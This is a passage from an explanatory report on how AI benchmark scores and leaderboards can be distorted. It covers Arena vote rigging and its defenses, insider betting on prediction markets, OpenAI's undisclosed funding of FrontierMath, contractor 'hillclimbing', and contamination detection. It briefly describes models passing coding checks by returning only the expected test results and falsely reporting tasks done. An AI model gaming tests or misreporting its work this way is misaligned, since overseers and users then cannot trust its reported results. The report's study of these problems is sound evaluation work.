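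Huang, Shen and colleagues tested whether removing a few honest votes would change the ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped first and second place, both held by versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much weaker opponent lowers a rating more than a loss to a close rival.

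The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so their order was very weak evidence of which was better. It doesn't mean that a cheat needs only two votes, because the researchers chose those two with hindsight and an outsider can't delete other people's votes.

Sports ratings can be fragile in the same way. In a set of 109,892 professional basketball results, removing 17 games changed the top team. The most robust AI ranking was MT-bench, where human experts judge answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. It probably helped that MT-bench covered only six models, since a ranking with more models is more likely to have two almost tied at the top.

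### What the defenses cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the problem to Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. They express the cost of an attack as:

C = ⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × b + d

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number Arena allows per account, a is the price of an account, b is the cost of each action and d is the cost of building a program to recognize the target. The brackets mean that the number of accounts is rounded up to a whole number. With no defenses, one account can perform all the actions and each action is almost free, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the recognition program.

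Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and limiting how often each account can be used means an attacker has to buy more of them. Suppose an account costs $1 and allows 50 prompts. An attacker who needs 45,000 prompts must buy 900 accounts, which adds $900. Logging in is little trouble for an honest user who already has an email address, but the requirement could put off people who want to stay anonymous, which might change which models do well.

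Refusing to count repeated prompts could be a much stronger defense. The attacker would have to find a new prompt each time and train the program to recognize the target's answers to it, at about $2.20 a prompt. The total depends on whether the rule covers only prompts that lead to a vote or every prompt:

| Move to first place from | Votes needed | Prompts needed | Cost if the rule covers votes | Cost if it covers all prompts |
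|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 696 | 45,000 | about $1,500 | $99,000 |
| Third | 1,668 | 110,000 | about $3,700 | $242,000 |
| Fourth | 1,880 | 120,000 | about $4,100 | $264,000 |
| Fifth | 3,127 | 206,000 | about $6,900 | about $453,000 |

The rule would do little to stop a developer that can recognize its own model's answers without any training, for example through a hidden watermark. The figures are also based on the simpler kind of attack. An attacker using Min and colleagues' method might need only about 500 prompts, or about $1,100 at $2.20 each. Min and colleagues tested several defenses of their own and still concluded that preventing vote rigging needs more work.

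Arena can also look for users with unusual voting patterns. Honest users tend to prefer the same models, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculated how unlikely each user's votes would be for a typical voter. The method caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those votes and cheated only when the target appeared.

To catch these more careful attackers, Arena could publish slightly inaccurate ratings. Anyone who copied them would repeat the errors, while honest voters wouldn't. But the errors would make the ranking less useful to everyone else. The test also wrongly flags about 1% of honest users, so if cheats are rare, most of those flagged will be innocent, as with the betting alerts in football.

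When the study came out, Arena already had bot protection, usage limits and a way to detect malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no defense would stop a rich attacker who hired enough real people. At one prompt a minute, 45,000 prompts would take 750 hours of work and cost $15,000 at $20 an hour.

### Would rigging a bet pay?

Suppose that a contract costs p dollars and that rigging raises its chance of winning to q. If a bettor buys n contracts and the rigging costs C, then:

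Average profit = n × (q − p) − C

Kalshi's terms for the daily contract set an "accountability level" of 25,000 contracts for each member. On US futures exchanges, this is usually the point at which the exchange can ask a trader to explain a position, so it isn't a firm limit. At 20 cents each, 25,000 contracts cost $5,000. If rigging raised the chance of winning from 20% to 70%, the average profit before other costs would be $12,500.

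On these illustrative odds, rigging would be very profitable if it cost $440 and still worthwhile at $1,500, but it would lose money at $15,000 or $99,000. To cover $99,000, the bettor would need 198,000 contracts, and trying to buy that many would push up the price. The defenses therefore only need to make rigging cost more than a bettor can win, and a bettor can't win much on a thinly traded contract.

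A real attempt would be riskier than the formula implies, because the votes have to take effect before one particular check and a rival can release a better model at any time. The difficulty also depends on the type of contract. On November 24, Google had the top three models, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. Rigging a Kalshi contract on the second model would have meant closing an 11-point gap. A bettor who wanted another company to win on Polymarket would have had to get that company's model past all three.

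In one respect, Arena is easier to rig than a sports match, because a bettor who can cast the votes alone doesn't need an accomplice who might later testify.

A developer willing to rig votes would probably do it for the ranking, which can be worth far more than a $12,500 bet. Its employees might also bet on the result.

All this evidence comes from simulations or from reanalyzing old votes, so it shows only what could happen. In the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. That was some reassurance in early 2025, but bettors had less reason to try before that December, when Polymarket's monthly volume first passed $10 million in DeFi Rate's figures, which begin in August.

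### Trading on what is about to happen

A bettor who knows the result early can profit without rigging it. On September 27, 2026, *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) listed Google at 8 cents to have the top model at the end of October. Google won, so a contract bought then paid more than 12 times its cost. Anyone who knew what Google was about to release would have had a big advantage, although many outsiders buy long shots too.

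In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who, in the words of one of its executives, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, according to the long extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*

Others may have done the same. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on events at OpenAI. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

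The Information reported a similar pattern in December 2025, when a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them.

These patterns are suspicious, but they aren't proof. Unusual Whales picked out accounts partly because they were new and had made large bets, so we would also need to know how many new accounts made large bets and lost. If dozens had bet on the wrong date for the browser, the 13 winners would look much less remarkable. The flagged trades were also mostly about release dates, not positions on Arena.

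Because of private testing, the people who run Arena and some of the developers' employees may have inside information that a new leader is coming while its betting contract is still cheap.

Trading on this knowledge is unfair to whoever sells the contract, but it doesn't make the ranking less accurate, so people who use Arena to choose a model lose nothing. Prediction markets have even courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provide a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Informed bets should indeed move prices closer to the truth, but ordinary traders pay for that accuracy with their losses, and they may stop trading if they expect to face insiders.

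Rigged votes make the ranking itself wrong, so they harm everyone who relies on it, including people who have never heard of Polymarket.

People who decide when to release a model can both know a result in advance and change it. An executive who knows that a strong model will be on Arena by Friday has inside information. If the executive delays the release until after Polymarket's noon check to win a bet, that also fixes the result. Every vote would still be genuine and Arena's ranking would be accurate, so an investigation of the leaderboard alone would find nothing wrong.

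### Who enforces the rules

OpenAI's policy forbids employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". The Information found that more companies were making sure their bans on insider trading in stocks also covered prediction markets. A company can fire an employee who breaks such a rule, but it has no power over a friend who places the bet.

Exchanges can see the bets their users place. On February 25, 2026, Kalshi announced that it had suspended one of the YouTube star MrBeast's editors and reported the editor to federal regulators. The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success on unlikely outcomes. GBH (2026) reported that this was the first time Kalshi had published the result of such an investigation. MrBeast then fired the editor (Pollard, 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after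 the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*).

US authorities have charged a Google engineer with using internal company data to trade on Polymarket, allegedly making about $1.2 million, according to headlines collected by Feedbagel. The data reportedly concerned Google searches, not AI models, but the charge shows that employees who trade on internal data in prediction markets can face prosecution as well as dismissal.

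A bettor who rigged Arena votes might also be easier to prosecute than a developer who inflated a score. The bettor would have taken money from identifiable traders on an exchange, and US commodities law forbids fraud and manipulation. A developer's victims are harder to identify, because a customer may have chosen the model for many reasons.

Finding such a bettor would be the difficult part. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain that shows each account's bets but not its owner's name, so anyone can look for suspicious bets, as Unusual Whales did. The votes, however, are in Arena's own records. An exchange that noticed heavy betting on a model that was unlikely to win could ask Arena to check the model's recent votes before the contract settled, but under Kalshi's usual timetable Arena would have only about a day to do it.

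## When the developer pays for the test: FrontierMath, Arena and Scale AI

An AI developer may be a customer of the people who run a benchmark, whereas a bettor who wants to distort it has to get past them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had most of the answers. Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta, sells training data to developers, helps write benchmarks and runs its own leaderboards. Nobody has publicly shown that any of this money bought a false score, but contractors have reportedly written training tasks to raise a model's ranking.

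### What the FrontierMath contributors didn't know

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch is a nonprofit funded mostly by the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

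On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rivals managed about 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions.

Epoch admitted this only after a critic published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access until around the o3 launch. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

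Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company. Epoch told only some of them, and the contract doesn't explain why it didn't tell the rest.

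OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders couldn't check it and developers often train on test data without noticing. Other commenters worried that a developer could test every experimental version of a model on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score. This wouldn't require training on the problems, and the agreement didn't clearly cover it.

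Some of the resulting gain would be luck, as with private variants on Arena. Suppose ten equally good versions of a model would each solve 25% of 180 problems on average. The standard deviation of a single score would be about 3.2 points, so the highest of the ten scores would be about 30%, or less if the versions tended to solve the same problems. The rest of the gain would be real, though it might not extend to other kinds of mathematics.

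### The 25% that became 10%

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) notes that OpenAI's original figure came from a prerelease version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that the results may also differ because OpenAI gave the model more computing time or better supporting software, or used a different selection of problems. An earlier edition of the benchmark had 180 problems, and Epoch used 290.

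The change of problems can't account for the gap by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 means 29. If the larger set contained the original 180, the released model could have solved at most 29 of them, or 16%. Differences in the model, the software or the computing time must also have contributed.

The low score is also some evidence against cheating. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so a model that had memorized them should have scored far above 10%. But the score is only weak evidence about the prerelease version, which Epoch hadn't tested.

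A held-out test would settle the matter. Besiroglu's reply suggested that one already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that it was still in development. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test first.

Under the final arrangement, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers, and only the questions for the other 53. In Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added later, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions it had. The results below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*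 for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

In Tier 4 all three models did better on the hidden problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce, probably because those problems are easier. In the lower tiers GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the comparison group had only 53 problems, so a gap of 7 or 8 points could easily arise by chance. The figures fit anything from no advantage to one of about 25 points, so they can't rule out a moderate benefit from access.

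The comparison used for Italian football crowds would allow for differences in difficulty, using a rival's model that had seen neither group of problems:

Benefit of access = (OpenAI model's score on known problems − its score on hidden ones) − (rival model's score on known problems − its score on hidden ones)

Even the hidden problems aren't perfectly secret, because Epoch has to send them to a developer's servers to test its model. Epoch seems aware of the risk, since it ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another company's servers "for data security". But it had to use OpenAI's services for models such as GPT-5.2 Pro, though there is no sign that OpenAI collected the questions.

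### FrontierMath in late 2026

Secrecy also made errors in the benchmark harder to find. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the benchmark had been public, any reader who solved a problem could have reported a wrong answer. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* notes that private benchmarks protect against contamination but are less transparent than open ones.

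The errors offer another way to check for cheating. A model that had memorized the old answer key would sometimes repeat the key's wrong answers, which a model that solved the problems itself would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but the top models can now solve nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected version, missing one of the 41 private problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 83%. Anthropic had no special access, so a developer doesn't need it to score well. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or otherwise misused them. The documented wrong is that Epoch and OpenAI kept the arrangement from people who had a right to know about it.

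Epoch now also has a test with no answer key that it could share or a funder could leak. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, selected them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

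### Arena's customers

OpenAI paid Epoch for one benchmark, while Arena has built a business on selling evaluations to developers and other companies. It launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). "Annualized" means that Arena was earning about $8.3 million a month, not that it had already made $100 million. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't guaranteed to recur.

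On October 8, 2026, Arena announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). One of the two lead investors, Khosla Ventures, was also an early investor in OpenAI.

Arena charges customers by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. In *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises*, Sacra infers from the rapid growth that Arena's early revenue came from a few large contracts, including with leading AI developers. If so, losing one customer could hurt Arena financially, which would give it a reason to avoid offending any of them.

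Arena answers that it is a neutral third party, as it described itself when it announced the October funding. Its ranking method gives that claim some support, since voting is blind and the published ranking code doesn't take payments into account. Under the published method, a company can't simply buy a higher Arena score.

But Arena also makes decisions that votes don't settle. It chooses how often each model appears, when to retire a model, when a score stops being preliminary and how to respond when a developer enters a misleading version. Any of these decisions could benefit a customer even if every vote were honest. Outsiders would need to know who the customers are to check that Arena treats them the same as non-customers. Arena could publish a list of its customers next to the leaderboard.

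The critics' stronger point is that a developer that buys detailed feedback from Arena's users can learn what they like and train its next model accordingly. In *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund describes how about 5 million people a month compare models for free and Arena sells the resulting rankings and analytics to the labs. The training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests how valuable this feedback might be. The ranking would still reflect real votes, but it would favor companies that could afford to buy the feedback.

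Arena also earns more when its customers run more tests, so if developers pay to test private variants, it has a reason to resist a cap on them. Money can't have been the original reason, though, because Arena was already defending the testing of multiple variants in spring 2025, before it had anything to sell.

Customers also have an interest in accurate results. A developer choosing between two versions of its own model gains nothing from inflated scores, and the ranking would be poor marketing if nobody believed it. Sportradar, which has bookmakers as customers, has similarly mixed incentives. Arena is probably most tempted to favor a big customer in small decisions, where the favoritism would be hard to notice.

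Those decisions now affect more than chat quality, because Arena has added an alignment leaderboard that tracks whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that a task is done. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. A buyer might reasonably treat these results as safety information, so the case for disclosing customers is stronger than it is for a popularity ranking.

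### How a contractor can raise a score without cheating

Scale AI has more roles than either Epoch or Arena. It started by labeling data and now also sells human feedback for training language models, evaluates models and owns the contractor platform Outlier, according to the *Scale AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its clients have included companies whose models it ranks. *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*, a case study of Scale's work, describes how Scale supplied about 5,000 human judgments an hour to train OpenAI's GPT-2.

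Suppose a developer asks a contractor to make its model better at building websites and plans to judge the work by a public benchmark. The contractor studies the benchmark's published examples and finds that a few kinds of task come up often. It pays people to write thousands of new tasks of those kinds, with good answers, and the developer trains the model on them. The training data contains no copied test questions, so a search for exact matches finds nothing. No one had to suggest cheating, because the contractor knows that a higher score will win it more work.

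For example, suppose the common kinds of task make up 60% of the benchmark but only 10% of what customers need. The model starts with a 40% success rate on everything, and the training raises it to 60% on the common kinds alone:

Benchmark score = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

Success in customers' work = 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%

The score rises by 12 points and the model's usefulness by two. If customers needed the same mix of tasks as the benchmark, the whole gain would be real, and the contractor would have done a good job. So whether training on benchmark-like tasks makes the score misleading depends on how well the benchmark represents the work people want done.

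The best-documented case involves xAI's Grok 3. According to AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors had worked on projects to raise the model's rank on a coding leaderboard. Workers on Scale's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that mirrored the tasks on WebDev Arena, where users vote on websites and apps that models build. Critics called this "hillclimbing", meaning step-by-step tuning toward a higher score. The projects apparently had the explicit goal of improving the ranking, though that isn't the same as an order to cheat.

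Arena's chief executive defended the work as a normal part of model development. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, objected. Developers do routinely pay people to write examples of tasks a model does poorly. But the defense is less convincing when the target is a particular leaderboard, because readers take a high position as a sign of general coding ability. The reported facts don't show how much the work raised Grok's score, or whether the model also got better at other coding tasks.

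Scale AI has warned about this kind of training. When it introduced a mathematics test called GSM1k, it said models can do "artificially well" on a test if they have memorized the questions or trained on very similar data. That warning would apply to at least some tasks modeled on a leaderboard. Scale AI published only 50 of GSM1k's 1,000 questions and asked developers not to train on variations of them.

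### What remains suspicion

Scale also helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of reasoning across many subjects. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* uses the exam's name to recruit people who can write questions that defeat AI models, along with reference solutions. The same workforce may therefore write both test questions and training examples. A worker who wrote a good chemistry question for the exam might later write a similar one for a paying client, without meaning any harm. This is a real risk, but there is no public evidence that it has happened.

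Developers also hire test writers directly. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* describes OpenAI paying people from various occupations to turn tasks from their past jobs into evaluations of its models. This is a sensible way to measure progress inside the company, but buyers would need outside confirmation before relying on the results, because the developer chooses the tasks, runs the test and decides what to publish.

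Scale's voting leaderboard raises a different problem, because it could favor a client's model even if every vote is honest. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that SEAL Showdown relies on voluntary, unpaid votes from contributors in more than 100 countries. If some of them have also rated answers used to train a client's model, that model has been trained on their preferences and could win more of their votes. Scale could reduce the problem by keeping voters and paid raters separate, or at least by publishing how much the two groups overlap.

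Scale has a motive to favor Meta, its largest shareholder with a 49% stake, when it ranks Meta's models alongside those of competitors. People who remember the Llama 4 episode may suspect that it does, but no documented case shows Scale changing a ranking for Meta or passing it hidden questions.

### Who checks the developers' scores

Several groups in 2026 test models themselves instead of relying on developers to do it, but some are more independent than others. Epoch runs its own evaluations and sometimes gets access before release, as it did with GPT-5.4. Developers pay for some of this work. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept control over publication. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch published the result. Technical errors had interrupted eight of the attempts, and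 Epoch generally counted those as failures. The case shows that a paid evaluator can publish a result that reflects poorly on its customer, though it doesn't prove that payment never influences evaluators.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, keeps some questions semi-private. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% or 53% on the foundation's first test, depending on the reasoning setting, and no more than 3% on the second.

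The foundation's third test shows why it matters who sets the conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every developer's model to the test, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI reported 99.9% in its launch announcement. It said in a footnote that it had used its own connecting software, that this software changed two settings to better match real-world use, and that it was not aimed at this test. Both scores can be accurate. A customer who will use OpenAI's software may care more about the higher score, but the lower one allows a fairer comparison between companies.

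Developers' figures are not always favorable to their own models. OpenAI reported in its announcement that Astra scored 4.5 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Within a week or so, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two models were tied. A new version of the index or different settings may explain the difference, which is another reason to publish the details of every test.

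An evaluator can also do without the developers' cooperation. The mathematicians behind the First Proof test used only publicly available models because they saw their work as a public service, Lauren Williams of Harvard University told Scientific American (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). That left ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups. Between them, they essentially solved six or seven of the ten problems. This approach tests what people can use, and no developer can threaten to withdraw early access, but the results can't inform the decision whether to release a model.

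### Disclosure rules so far

Benchmark makers don't seem to follow a common disclosure standard. Research reviewed by Eriksson and colleagues found that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, when and how. They argue that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency as the AI systems they measure.

After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to make both public. It has largely kept this promise for FrontierMath itself, and its reports give the exact number of problems and solutions OpenAI holds. Other sites also repeat the disclosure, including Our World in Data, which puts it beside the FrontierMath scores.

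Commenters on the LessWrong post asked for more, including a written ban on training and legally binding commitments. One suggested that outsiders regularly ask evaluators whether they have undisclosed funders, with "can't reply" as a permitted answer. An evaluator bound by a secrecy clause could then reveal that the clause exists without breaking it. If someone had asked Epoch this in November 2024, the mathematicians might have known to ask more before handing over their problems.

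Tennis moved its investigators into an independent agency. Separating AI evaluators from the business in the same way would go further than disclosure, but it would require funding from somewhere other than the companies being tested.

Epoch's rules wouldn't have exposed the reported work on Grok 3, because they cover people who make benchmarks, not people who write training data for a developer. A developer could disclose such work by stating, next to each published score, whether it or a contractor had written training tasks with that benchmark in mind.

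## Inflated scores on fixed question sets, and how they are detected

A developer can get an inflated score on a fixed set of questions without paying anyone, and may not know that the score is inflated. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, then the usual benchmark for coding ability, because leading models had been trained on some of the answers and many of the benchmark's tests were faulty. Researchers can often detect such inflation, but their methods rarely show whether the developer intended it.

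### How a score gets ahead of ability

Contamination can happen by accident even when developers try to prevent it. They commonly delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss reworded questions. A developer can also train on the test questions deliberately, and an outsider who finds that a model has memorized the answers usually can't tell whether the contamination was accidental or deliberate.

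Suppose a model can solve a share a of the questions by itself and has memorized the answers to a share m, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Then:

Score = a + m × (1 − a)

Suppose a model can solve 50% of the questions and has memorized the answers to 20% of them, including half that it could have solved anyway. It scores 60%, ten points too high. A model that can solve 95% of the questions gains only one point from the same memorized answers, because it could already solve nearly all of them. Contamination therefore distorts a score most when the questions are hard for the model.

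A model can also score too high without knowing any answers. Most fixed benchmarks use a program to mark answers, and it checks only what its author specified. If a coding task counts as done when ten tests pass, a model can write code that returns the ten expected results and does nothing else.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's bug reports and feature requests come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after the fix, while the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

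The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair problems. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

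Most of these problems had tests that required a detail missing from the description. One test failed any fix that didn't include a function named "get_annotation". In another case, the original repair fixed three bugs and the tests checked for all three, but the description covered only one.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84%, so the leading models were already scoring close to the highest that could be expected without cheating.

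Faulty tests lower scores, but they also favor models that have memorized the original fixes, because those models can reproduce function names that the tests require and the problem descriptions omit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included both the parameter and roughly when the project had added it.

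Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, so a few remembered details could raise a score by about as much as the top score had gained in six months. This doesn't prove that memory produced the gain, since earlier models may have remembered answers too.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 rounds of prompts for each. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so the evidence can't establish which developer's model was most affected.

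*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two earlier studies that had also raised doubts. Aleithan and colleagues (2024) found that for about a third of successful fixes, the solution was in the bug report or the comments below it. Liang and colleagues (2025) found that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53% for files outside it. The second figure shows how often a model can get a path right without having seen the benchmark.

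### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% were unsolvable. The estimates are compatible because a broken task can still be possible to pass.

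*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that top score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Some of those passes may have been good guesses about what the tests required, and others were probably copied. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

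### The twin test

One way to measure score inflation is to write new questthat match the old ones in difficulty and compare a model's scores on the two sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new set, Scale AI's GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

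Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and, without using AI, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Reviewers checked the results, and a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed these checks. The team then discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.

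The comparison is valid only if the two sets of problems are closely matched, so the researchers tested this in several ways. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8k existed also each scored about the same on both sets.

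Newer models gave mixed results. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. The first version of *A Careful Examination*, from May 2024, reported drops of up to 13 percentage points across all models, but Zhang and colleagues lowered the maximum to 8 in their last revision that November. The Phi and Mistral families stood out in both versions, so the main finding held.

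Luck can't explain an 8-point drop. If a model solves 80% of problems of this kind, chance alone would typically make its scores on 1,319 old questions and 1,205 new ones differ by about 1.6 points. But a 3-point gap could easily be chance, especially when researchers test dozens of models and notice the largest gaps.

Models could score lower on new questions simply because the questions are harder. Wolfers's symmetry test failed because honest basketball games turned out not to be symmetric, and a badly matched question set would mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because they measured how hard the questions were for people. If anything, GSM1k was slightly easier, so the drop in scores would understate the inflation.

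A real gap doesn't prove that the model was trained on the questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or kept whichever version of the model did best on the benchmark.

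The twin test can also miss contamination. A strong model may have memorized many answers and still show no gap, because it can also solve the new questions. Zhang and colleagues think this is the more likely reason the leading models did well. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to keep test questions away from only one of its models.

The twin test also does not catch a developer that trains a model on thousands of problems in the benchmark's style. The model will do well on both sets, even if it is no better at other mathematics.

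### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, look for a trace that memorizing a benchmark can leave behind. A language model assigns a probability to any text. If a benchmark's questions are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The basic test has four steps:

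1. Put the questions in their published order and compute the probability the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions at random and compute the probability again.
3. Repeat this until there are 99 shuffled versions.
4. Count how many shuffled versions are more probable than the original, and call this number k.

The result is:

p = (k + 1) / (99 + 1)

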